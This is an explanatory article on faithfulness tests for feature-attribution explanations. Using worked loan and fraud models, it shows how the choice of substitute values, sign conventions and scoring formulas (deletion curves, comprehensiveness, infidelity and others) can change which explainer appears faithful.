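# Replacement-based faithfulness tests for feature attributions: how the choice of substitute values changes the verdict

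## What a replacement test is and why it needs substitute values

A replacement test checks an explanation that scores each input of a machine-learning model for its contribution to one prediction. The tester changes some of the inputs, runs the model again and compares the change in output with the scores. If an explanation attributes a loan refusal mostly to missed payments, changing that input should change the output substantially, while changing an input with a score near zero should have little effect. Developers can use these tests to choose between explanation methods, and auditors can use them to judge whether the reasons a company gives for an automated decision are the ones its model used.

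To change an input, the tester has to replace its original value with another one. The new value is called the substitute value, or sometimes a baseline, a reference or an imputed value.

### A loan model and its scores

A trained model is a function that takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and returns a number, such as an estimate of the risk that a borrower will default. The features are the columns in a table of loan applications, the pixels in an image, the time steps in a recording, or the words in a text.

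Suppose a lender's model has only three features: yearly income and current debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of payments the applicant missed in the last two years. It computes

risk = 50 − 0.5 × income + 1 × debt + 10 × missed payments

and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 60. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 26 and two missed payments scores 76, so the lender refuses. The average score in the lender's records is 45. Real credit models can have hundreds of features and no formula that a person could read; this one is small so that the reader can check the arithmetic.

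An attribution is the number an explanation assigns to a feature to represent its contribution to one prediction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes any explanation of this type as a list with one entry per feature. Here is such a list for the refused applicant.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Average value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | +10 |
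| Debt | 26 | 20 | +6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +15 |

The attributions add up to 31, which is the gap between this applicant's score of 76 and the average of 45. They apply only to this applicant. Someone with an income of 90 would get an attribution of −15 for income, because a high income lowers the risk score.

### Where the scores come from

An explainer is a method that produces attributions. The attributions in the table come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution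 is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

Saliency, which uses plain gradients, is older and takes less computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) score each pixel by how steeply the output changes in response to a tiny change in that pixel. On the loan model, saliency gives 10 for missed payments, 1 for debt and 0.5 for income. These scores are the same for every applicant because a linear formula has the same slope everywhere.

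The gradient can also be zero for a feature whose value mattered a lot to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives no credit to the only feature. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the real input and the baseline.

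These explainers often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Anyone relying on an attribution therefore has to ask which explainer to believe.

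### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Many papers call this "fidelity". It is separate from whether the explanation looks sensible to a person, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, warn that confirmation bias makes the two easy to confuse.

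An explanation can look wrong to a person and still describe the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME put much of the weight for one message on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. A person would not sort the messages this way, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a model could easily have learned to rely on it. An explanation that picked out theological words would have looked much more plausible but hidden the fault.

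The distinction matters legally for lenders. US creditors who refuse an application must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that sounds right to the applicant but played no part in the score does not meet that standard.

Faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no known correct attribution to compare against. A lender can test a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower defaults, but no later event reveals how much of the prediction should be attributed to income. Even complete knowledge of the model may not settle the question. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the starting point for both is 0. Integrated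 gradients gives all the credit for the output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the starting point. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Although the model is fully known, they call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers.

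Models with formulas fixed in advance provide the nearest thing to an answer key for attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, derives correct attributions from the formulas, but relative to a baseline, which is zero unless otherwise specified. The correct answers therefore already depend on a choice of substitute value. For example, the refused applicant's attributions would be −20 for income, +26 for debt and +20 for missed payments if measured from zero instead of from the averages.

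Without an answer key, testers rely on the model's output, the only thing they can observe as often as they like. Subhash and colleagues describe faithfulness as capturing the model's true decision-making process, but a replacement test records only inputs and outputs. It therefore provides evidence about the model's behaviour, and about its inner workings only as far as they can be inferred from that behaviour.

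### Removing a feature means giving it another value

Most models need a value for every feature, so we can't simply remove a feature to see what it contributes. The loan formula, for example, returns no score without a figure for income. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods based on removing features, and points out that each has to adopt some convention for what removal means because most models can't make a prediction with a feature missing.

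One convention for removing a feature is to train a new model without it. A full set of comparisons then needs a separate model for every subset of features, which is more than a million models for 20 features, and the results describe those new models, not the one the lender used. A replacement test keeps the original model and changes the input, so it needs a substitute value. Leaving the income cell blank does not avoid this. If the software stores a blank as zero, the test has substituted an income of zero, and the risk score rises from 76 to 96.

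Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose the substitute values. The simplest choice is a fixed value, such as zero, the feature's average, or, for images, a uniform grey. The main alternative is to draw values at random from the data, in one of two ways, and average the model's outputs.

A marginal draw takes a value from the feature's own distribution and ignores the other features. To replace the refused applicant's income, the tester picks the income of any past applicant. A conditional draw takes a value from the feature's distribution given the values of the other features, so the tester picks only from the incomes of people with a debt of about 26 and two missed payments. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely will be in lending data.

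Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional draws and then simplify in two steps. If the features are independent, marginal draws are enough. If the model is also linear, a single input with the averages filled in gives the same result as averaging over many draws. Both assumptions make computation easier but are often false. Conditional draws, however, are hard to make because the records may hold only a few applicants who match on everything else, and perhaps none when there are many features, so the tester has to estimate the distribution. This is why the standard SHAP software uses marginal draws by default, as Covert and colleagues note.

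Marginal draws also have a drawback, because they can combine feature values that cannot occur together. Suppose the lender adds two features, the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last missed payment. For someone whose first account is two years old, a marginal draw may well produce a missed payment nine years ago. No such person can exist, so the model had no examples of one to learn from. An input unlike those the model was trained on is called an out-of-distribution input, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary because training did not constrain it. Fixed values can cause the same problem, as when a tester paints half a photograph grey.

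This makes a drop in output after a replacement ambiguous, because the feature may have mattered or the altered input may just have been strange. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty explainer, so they argued for their method from axioms instead. They acknowledged that the problem is smaller for linear and logistic models, which are simple enough that removing a feature causes no strange interactions.

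No outside authority settles the choice of substitute values. The official interpretation of the US lending rules gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons for a refusal. Both compare the applicant with an average, but one uses the average of everyone who applied and the other uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues examine a third method, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. All three comparisons are reasonable, but they may give different reasons for the same refusal.

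### The test, step by step

With a substitute value in hand, the test itself is short.

1. Pick a prediction. Here it is the refused applicant's score of 76. With a classifier the tester follows the probability of the class the model first predicted, and keeps to that class even if an altered input tips the model towards another.
2. Pick the features to replace. The tester can take them singly, in random groups, or in a growing set that starts with the highest attribution.
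3. Pick the substitute values. In this run they are the averages: 60 for income, 20 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments.
4. Query the model on each altered input and leave the other features as they were. Replacing missed payments gives a risk score of 61, replacing income gives 66, and replacing debt gives 70.
5. Compare the changes with the attributions. The score fell by 15, 10 and 6, and the SHAP attributions for the same features were 15, 10 and 6.
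6. Aggregate. The tester combines the comparisons into one number for this explanation, repeats the procedure on many applicants, and averages. Doing this for several explainers gives a ranking.

The test's verdict is the result of the last step, either a score or a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues divide the procedure into comparisons (which altered inputs to try), assessment (what counts as a good response from the model) and aggregation, and they rewrite eight published criteria in those terms. The criteria differ in all three parts, and the differences in the formulas for steps 5 and 6 alone are enough that the same explanation can score well under one criterion and badly under another.

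In this run, SHAP matches perfectly. Saliency does worse because it ranks debt above income, although replacing income changed the model's output more. The choice of substitutes favored SHAP, since its attributions measure distance from the average and the substitutes in step 3 were also averages. If step 3 had used zeros, replacing debt would have produced the largest drop, and the same SHAP attributions, which rank debt last, would not have matched.

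## Turning replacements into a faithfulness score

After running the model on the altered inputs, the tester needs a formula to compare the attributions with the changes in output. The least strict published formulas check only whether the top-ranked features matter as a group, while stricter ones check the whole ranking or the sizes of the attributions.

Nearly all of them start from the same quantity. Let f(x) be the model's output on the original input x, and let S be the set of features the tester replaces. Then

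drop(S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced)

The substitute values affect the score through this second term. In the test of the refused loan applicant, the drops were 15 for missed payments, 10 for income and 6 for debt. A higher output has to mean more support for the prediction being explained. The risk score already meets this requirement when explaining a refusal, but for an approved applicant the tester would reverse its sign.

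### Correlating one feature at a time

The simplest score replaces each feature on its own and correlates the drops with the attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used it to compare LIME, SHAP and a network of their own design. If aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the score is

single-feature correlation = corr over all features i of ( aᵢ , drop({i}) )

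Here corr is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the pairs of numbers lie on a rising straight line. A higher score is better. On the loan model, SHAP scores 1 and saliency scores 0.87.

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. The score therefore measures the relative sizes of the attributions, not whether 15 points is the right amount for missed payments. When there are few features, rough attributions can also score high. For this applicant, attributions of 2 for income, 1 for debt and 3 for missed payments would still score 0.998, although they preserve little more than the order.

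Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that, for an ordinary image classifier, the tester has to imitate removal by making pixels black or giving them an average value. Their own network computes a coefficient for each feature, multiplies the feature by it and combines the products, so they could remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. They argue that this makes the evaluation more reliable. It also makes the test easier for their network, because when the products are added, removing a feature changes the sum by exactly its coefficient times its value, and the explanation already contains both numbers.

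### When either of two features is enough

Replacing one feature at a time can miss very important features. Suppose the lender has a fraud model that returns 1 if the applicant's tax number is invalid or the address is on a blocklist, and 0 otherwise. The model also receives the hour of the application but ignores it. One application has both problems, so the model returns 1. The substitutes are a valid tax number, an address not on the blocklist, and noon.

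| Features replaced | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number | 1 | 0 |
| Address | 1 | 0 |
| Hour | 1 | 0 |
| Tax number and address | 0 | 1 |

Correcting either the tax number or the address alone changes nothing because the other is enough to trigger the flag. Single replacements therefore can't distinguish these two features, which caused the flag, from the one the model ignores. The correlation is also undefined because it requires the drops to vary, and here they are all zero.

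Arya and colleagues (2019), whose metrics Subhash and colleagues describe in their survey, also compute a correlation in the opposite direction. They keep one feature at its original value, replace all the others and measure how much of the output remains. This works on the fraud model, because the tax number or the address alone gives 1 and the hour alone gives 0. But it would fail on a model that raises a flag only when both problems are present, since neither feature alone would produce any output.

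A more general remedy is to replace several features together. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness this way:

faithfulness correlation = corr over sets S of n features of ( sum of aᵢ for i in S , drop(S) )

1. Choose the set size n and a substitute value for each feature.
2. Draw a random set of n features.
3. Replace them all, record the drop, and add up their attributions.
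4. Repeat for many sets and correlate the sums with the drops.

A higher correlation again means more faithful attributions. The Shapley attributions for the flagged application are 0.5 for the tax number, 0.5 for the address and 0 for the hour. With n = 2, the three possible pairs of features have attribution sums of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and drops of 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 1.

Bhatt and colleagues let the tester choose the substitute. The options they mention are an input for which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and values learned by a generative model. They also sample sets of features instead of trying them all, and acknowledge that this may make the estimate inaccurate.

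The set size also matters. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that small sets test the importance of individual features, while large sets test their combined importance. If the fraud model had 100 features, a random set of 10 would include both the tax number and the address in only about 0.9% of draws. Nearly every drop would be zero, and the score would depend on the few draws that included both. Sets of 50 would include both about a quarter of the time, but would change half the values in each input.

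### Curves that depend only on the ranking

A deletion curve does not use random sets. The tester sorts the features by attribution, replaces the top one, then the top two, and continues until all are replaced, recording the output each time. If the ranking is right, the output should fall early. The score is the area under the curve, which for equal steps is roughly its average height:

deletion score = average over k = 0, 1, …, d of f(x with the top k features replaced)

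where d is the number of features. Low is good. The loan applicant's curves, with averages as substitutes, are as follows.

| Explainer | None replaced | Top 1 | Top 2 | All 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 76 | 61 | 51 | 45 | 58.25 |
| Saliency | 76 | 61 | 55 | 45 | 59.25 |

All the explainers' curves share the same starting and ending points, so their averages can differ only because of the order in which features are replaced. SHAP has the lower average because it ranks income above debt. Any other explainer with the same ranking would also get 58.25, however wrong the sizes of its attributions were.

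Some papers average the drop in output instead of the output itself, so a higher score is better. Samek and colleagues did this for image heatmaps and called the score the "area over the perturbation curve". According to Shanklin and colleagues, Samek's team divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel regions in its main experiments and filled the highest-ranked regions with uniformly random pixel values. On the loan model, the average drop is 17.75 for SHAP and 16.75 for saliency, which is 76 minus the average output in each case.

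For an insertion curve, the tester instead starts with every feature replaced and restores the original values, most important first. The output should recover quickly, so a large area under the curve is good. SHAP's curve for the applicant is 45, 60, 70, 76, which averages 62.75, while saliency's averages 61.75. For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the picture, so the substitute for each pixel depended on its neighbours.

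Software for these curves is often written for images. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) wanted to compute a deletion score called Selectivity on 32 tabular datasets, but the version in Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, was designed for images. They reshaped each table row into an image format so that the library would treat every feature as a pixel. Their Selectivity scores lie between 0 and 1, and lower is better, whereas higher is better for their other faithfulness metric, a single-feature correlation.

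Because the replacements accumulate, the curve can show the interaction in the fraud model. Replacing the tax number and then the address brings the output to 0 in two steps. If an explainer ranked the hour second, reaching 0 would take three steps.

### Testing only the top features

Many explanations show the user a short list of features and nothing else, and a tester may want to check only that list. DeYoung and colleagues devised two scores for this purpose, for models that classify text. If R is the set of features on the list, then in Shanklin and colleagues' notation

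comprehensiveness = drop(R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the features in R kept)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakened when the listed features were removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the listed features alone kept the prediction almost as strong. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a higher score means the features were less sufficient, and Subhash and colleagues rename it "(in)sufficiency".

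DeYoung and colleagues delete words from the text, so they don't have to choose a substitute value. For a table of loan data, the tester has to supply one. With averages as substitutes and a list of two features, SHAP's list is missed payments and income, which gives a comprehensiveness of 25 and a sufficiency of 6. Saliency's list is missed payments and debt, which gives a comprehensiveness of 21 and a sufficiency of 10. With a list of one feature, the two explainers tie because both rank missed payments first.

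The length of the list therefore affects the verdict. One way to address this is to average the score over several lengths. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The average also depends partly on how the features are ranked, because a feature near the top appears on more of the lists.

On a model as simple as the loan formula, comprehensiveness and sufficiency give the same information, because they always add up to the full gap of 31. When features interact, the two scores can conflict. Suppose an explanation of the fraud flag lists only the tax number. Its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score for this application, because the flag remains when the tax number is corrected. Its sufficiency is also 0, but that is the best possible score, because the invalid tax number is enough to raise the flag. Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts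 by observing that a list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. In the fraud case, only the second claim is true.

The prediction gaps also test a top group, but the tester adds a small amount of random noise to the input's own feature values instead of moving them to a common reference point. For the prediction gap on important features (PGI), the tester adds noise to the top k features and holds the rest fixed. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the reverse.

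PGI = average over noise draws of | f(x) − f(x with noise added to the top k) |

PGU = average over noise draws of | f(x) − f(x with noise added to all but the top k) |

Higher PGI and lower PGU indicate a more faithful explanation. Testers usually compute each gap for every k and take the area under the resulting curve. Both gaps use the absolute change in the prediction because the effects of upward and downward noise would otherwise cancel, and on a linear model the average would be zero for every explanation.

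These scores favour explanations of the model's behaviour close to the input. If the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the applicant's raw values and takes k = 2, the PGI is almost equal for the two explainers, at 7.99 for SHAP and 8.02 for saliency, while the PGU is 0.80 for SHAP and 0.40 for saliency. Saliency therefore does better on both scores, although it lost every comparison that used average values. Its list omits income, but a small change in income has little effect on the risk score. Income mattered in the earlier comparisons because the applicant's income was far from the average, so replacing it with the average changed it much more than small noise does.

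The units of the noise matter too. One unit of noise changes income by $1,000 but changes the number of missed payments by one. Unless the tester first puts the features on comparable scales, the score partly reflects the units the lender used to record its data.

### Checking the size of the attributions

Yeh and colleagues proposed a stricter score, which they call infidelity. It treats an explanation as a prediction of how much the output will change and measures the error in that prediction:

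infidelity = average over perturbations I of ( I₁a₁ + … + I_d a_d − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

The perturbation I lists each feature's original value minus its replacement. If the tester replaces the applicant's income of 40 with 60, the entry for income is 40 − 60 = −20 and the other entries are zero. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact. Unlike a correlation, infidelity has no upper limit, and its units are the square of the output's units, so a value for one model cannot be compared with a value for another.

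The formula requires each attribution to be a slope, the change in output per unit change in the feature. SHAP's attributions are already total changes. With SHAP's 10 for income, the formula gives a predicted drop of −200, while the actual drop is 10, so the explanation fails badly for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Dividing each SHAP attribution by the distance between the applicant's value and the average gives −0.5 for income, 1 for debt and 10 for missed payments. These are the coefficients of the loan formula, and their infidelity is zero. Yeh and colleagues warn that the two kinds of attribution capture different things and should be compared separately.

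The tester has to convert the attributions accordingly, and published metrics differ in how they do this. An overview of explanation metrics by the German research centre DFKI lists three practices: comparing output changes with the raw attributions, scaling the attributions by the size of the perturbation, and summing the attributions of the changed features. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) multiplies the predicted change by a scaling factor.

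The choice of substitutes becomes a choice of how to draw I. Yeh and colleagues suggest several options:

- move all the features, or a subset of them, to a fixed baseline;
- use a baseline with random noise added, so that the result does not depend on its exact value;
- draw from several baselines;
- for images, remove square patches, because a model can often recover a few scattered pixels from their neighbours.

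*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) instead multiplies each feature by a random number between 0 and 1. The applicant's income would then fall between 0 and 40 and never reach the average of 60.

Once the tester has fixed these perturbations, finding the attributions with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem, like fitting a regression line. Yeh and colleagues show that the solution is often an existing explainer. Making tiny changes to one feature at a time gives the gradient. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives occlusion, which scores each feature by the resulting drop in output. Zeroing random sets of features, with particular weights on the set sizes, gives the Shapley value. An explainer can therefore score best because the test used the same perturbations as its definition.

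A poor choice of perturbations can also make the test too easy. If the tester only replaces all the loan features with averages at once, any explanation whose predicted changes add up to 31 has an infidelity of zero, even one that attributes all 31 points to debt. On the fraud model, replacing one feature at a time gives a perfect score to an explanation that assigns zero to every feature, and penalizes the Shapley attributions. If the tester replaces all the features together, the Shapley attributions predict the change exactly and the all-zero explanation does not.

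The choice of score can change which explanation ranks best, even when the substitute values are fixed. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on–off features that outputs 20 when all are on, and used zero as the substitute value. They scored three explanations of that output, replacing one feature at a time for infidelity and using the top two features for the other scores.

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
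|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best under one score. The explanation with zero infidelity matches all four single-feature drops exactly, but it comes last on the other two scores. Its top two features have little effect as a pair, which can't be inferred from the single-feature drops.

### Signed and absolute changes

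Replacing a feature can raise the output. Another refused applicant has an income of 90, a debt of 30, three missed payments and a risk score of 65. Replacing income with the average raises the score by 15, replacing debt lowers it by 10, and replacing missed payments lowers it by 25. The SHAP attributions are −15 for income, 10 for debt and 25 for missed payments.

Ranking features by signed attribution puts income last, because it is evidence against the refusal, while ranking them by absolute size puts it second, ahead of debt. A third convention, which Subhash and colleagues found in work by Wang and colleagues, is to rank only features with positive attributions, which excludes income.

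With signed ranking, the top two features are missed payments and debt, and the comprehensiveness is 35. With absolute ranking, they are missed payments and income, whose effects partly cancel, so the comprehensiveness is only 10. The deletion score is 45 for the signed order and 51.25 for the absolute order. Taking the absolute value of the total drop does not undo this cancellation, because it happens inside the model.

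For correlations, the attributions and the drops have to be either both signed or both absolute values. The signed attributions correlate perfectly with the signed drops of −15, 10 and 25. If the tester's code takes absolute values of the drops but leaves the attributions signed, the correlation falls to 0.54, even though the explanation is exactly right. Taking absolute values of only the attributions also gives 0.54. This second mistake is easy to make with saliency, which many programs report without signs.

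Published definitions differ on whether to keep the sign of the change. Shanklin and colleagues define comprehensiveness as a signed drop, while Subhash and colleagues take its absolute value. An explanation that listed only income as the reason for this refusal would score 15 with the absolute value and −15 without it. The signed score is better for a notice to the applicant, since a high income was no reason to refuse. For a developer who wants to know which inputs the model relies on, absolute changes make more sense, because income moved the score further than debt did.

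### The scores side by side

| Score | Features replaced at once | Substitute normally used | Good direction | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation | One | A fixed value, such as zero or the mean; black or average pixels for images | High | Relative sizes |
| Faithfulness correlation | A random set of fixed size | A fixed value, such as the training mean | High | Relative sizes, summed over sets |
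| Deletion curve | One more at each step, highest-ranked first | A fixed value, or random pixel values for images | Low area (high if averaging drops) | Order |
| Insertion curve | All at the start, then one fewer at each step | A blurred copy for images; a fixed value for tables | High area | Order |
| Comprehensiveness | The top group | None for text, where words are deleted; a fixed value for tables | High | Correct top group |
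| Sufficiency | Everything outside the top group | As for comprehensiveness | Low | Correct top group |
| PGI | The top group | The input's own value plus small noise | High | Correct top group, for small changes |
| PGU | Everything outside the top group | The input's own value plus small noise | Low | Correct top group, for small changes |
| Infidelity | One, several or all | Whatever the tester specifies, often a baseline plus noise | Low | Exact sizes |

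## Why an explanation passes with one substitute value and fails with another

Changing the substitute value can reverse the verdict even when the model, input, explanation and scoring formula stay the same. A linear model with three features shows why and is simple enough to check by hand.

### One model and three substitutes

The model is

f = 4a + b + 2c

and the input is a = 1, b = 5 and c = 1, which gives an output of 11. The means of the features in the training data are 1, 2 and 0. The tester replaces one feature at a time with zero, then repeats the test with the means. In a third run, the tester adds one unit to each feature's own value, again one feature at a time.

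| Feature | Weight | Own value | Mean | Drop with zero | Drop with the mean | Rise after adding one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose three explainers attribute this output to its features. The gradient gives the weights themselves, 4, 1 and 2. Gradient times input multiplies each weight by the feature's value, giving 4, 5 and 2. SHAP, as on the loan model, multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its mean, giving 0, 3 and 2. The single-feature correlations between these attributions and the changes in output are as follows.

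| Explainer | Attributions | One-unit offset | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 1, 2 | +1.00 | −0.14 | −1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 4, 5, 2 | −0.14 | +1.00 | +0.14 |
| SHAP | 0, 3, 2 | −1.00 | +0.14 | +1.00 |

The gradient gets the best possible score with the one-unit offset and the worst possible score with the mean, where SHAP does better. Someone who ran only the mean test would conclude that the gradient ranks the features backwards. The results differ this much because the gradient and SHAP attributions in this example add up to 4 for every feature, so they rank the features in opposite orders. With most models the results would differ less, but the choice of substitute value would still be the cause.

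The one-unit column compares the attributions with rises in output. Applying the usual drop formula to the same run would give −4, −1 and −2, and the gradient's score would flip to −1.00. Subtracting one unit instead of adding it avoids this, because the drops are then 4, 1 and 2.

The deletion score depends only on the ranking and gives the same three winners. Lower values are better in this table, and the offset run subtracts one unit.

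| Explainer | Order of replacement | One-unit offset | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a, c, b | 6.75 | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| Gradient times input | b, a, c | 7.75 | 4.75 | 8.25 |
| SHAP | b, c, a | 8.25 | 5.25 | 7.75 |

Scores in different columns are not comparable, since the curves end at different outputs.

### The rule for linear models

A linear model adds up one term per feature, plus a constant. If the tester replaces the value xᵢ of one feature with a substitute sᵢ, all the other terms stay the same and cancel, which leaves

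drop({i}) = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢsᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − sᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The drop is the weight times the distance between the feature's own value and the substitute. The model determines only the weight, while the tester's choice of substitute determines the distance. Choosing a substitute therefore means choosing a question.

| Substitute | Drop | What the tester is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | wᵢ × xᵢ | How much of the output comes from this feature's term? |
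| Mean mᵢ | wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) | How much does this feature's distance from the average add to the output? |
| Own value minus one unit | wᵢ | How much does the output change when the feature changes by one unit? |

The rule also shows when two substitutes with different names are the same. Many programs standardize features before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Setting a standardized feature to zero sets it to its mean, so a "zero" test on such a model is a mean test.

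All three explanations describe this model correctly. Multiplying the gradient (4, 1, 2) by the features' own values (1, 5, 1) gives gradient times input, and multiplying it by their distances from the means (0, 3, 1) gives SHAP. The reverse conversion doesn't always work. Feature a's SHAP attribution and its distance from the mean are both 0, so its weight of 4 can't be recovered from them.

Part of the rule holds for a wider class of models. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, consider models that add up a separate, possibly curved, function of each feature. Replacing a feature still changes the output by an amount that does not depend on the other features. That amount equals the feature's Shapley value when the Shapley calculation uses the test's substitute as its reference. Ranking by Shapley value then gives the best possible curve. The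 same ranking remains best if the model passes the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does to produce a probability. Many credit scorecards have this form.

### When a feature already has the substitute value

In the example, a has the largest weight, but replacing it with its mean has no effect because it is already at its mean. The drop would be zero even if the weight were 400. SHAP's attribution for a is also zero, so SHAP passes the mean test perfectly, and the result doesn't show that the model is very sensitive to a.

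Whether the zero is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. In the loan model from the earlier sections, an income of 60 is average, so it doesn't explain why an applicant's risk score differs from the average of 45. A drop of zero is correct for a reader asking that question. It would mislead a developer checking what would happen if the income figure were wrong, because an error of 20 would change the risk score by 10.

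Any fixed substitute, including zero, hides the effect of features that already have that value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and integrated gradients also starts from 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, although such a reading would be fatal. In images, a black starting point gives no credit to black pixels, even when the object in the picture is black. The same happens in a replacement test on the loan model. If an applicant has no missed payments, substituting zero changes nothing, so the test can't show that the clean record helped. Substituting the average of 0.5 raises the risk score by 5. The problem is largest in tables with many yes–no columns, since most of them may be zero in any given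 row.

Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging integrated gradients over many starting points, so that a feature is unlikely to match all of them. This doesn't help on a linear model, because values drawn above and below the feature's own value change the output in opposite directions. The average drop is again the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so a feature at its mean still shows no effect unless the tester averages the absolute changes.

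Shifting a feature by a fixed amount always changes its value, so on a linear model the test never misses a feature the model uses. On a nonlinear model, it can still miss a feature where the output is flat. In the one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output stops rising once the feature reaches 1, so moving a value of 2 up or down by one unit leaves the output unchanged.

Some methods use the blind spot on purpose. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explain a house price by comparing the house with a similar one, as an estate agent would. Features the two houses share get no attribution, so the explanation covers only their differences. This helps a buyer compare the houses, but it does not show how heavily the model weights the shared features.

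### Which explainers are best with zero and with noise

Picard and colleagues derived results of this kind for deletion and insertion curves. Their first proposition is that, on a linear model with zero as the substitute, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the lowest possible deletion score. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and scores each feature by the average output when that feature is visible. With a reference of zero, the first three methods score each feature as its weight times its value. RISE gives half that amount plus a constant, so it ranks the features in the same order.

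The proof depends on how many times each drop enters the score. Replacing the first feature lowers all d altered outputs, replacing the second lowers d − 1, and replacing the last lowers only one. The total is therefore smallest when the features are replaced in order from largest drop to smallest. With zero as the substitute, each drop is the feature's weight times its value, so an explainer has to rank the features by that product.

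In the second proposition, the tester adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each selected feature's value instead of setting it to zero. Picard and colleagues state that saliency and SmoothGrad then have the lowest deletion score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, so on a linear model it gives the weights, as saliency does.

The direction of this second result is wrong as printed. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so with positive weights it raises the output instead of lowering it. In the three-feature example, the output rises on average by 2 for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for c.

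| Order | After one feature | After two | After three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight first (a, c, b) | 13 | 14 | 14.5 | 41.5 |
| Lowest weight first (b, c, a) | 11.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 38.5 |

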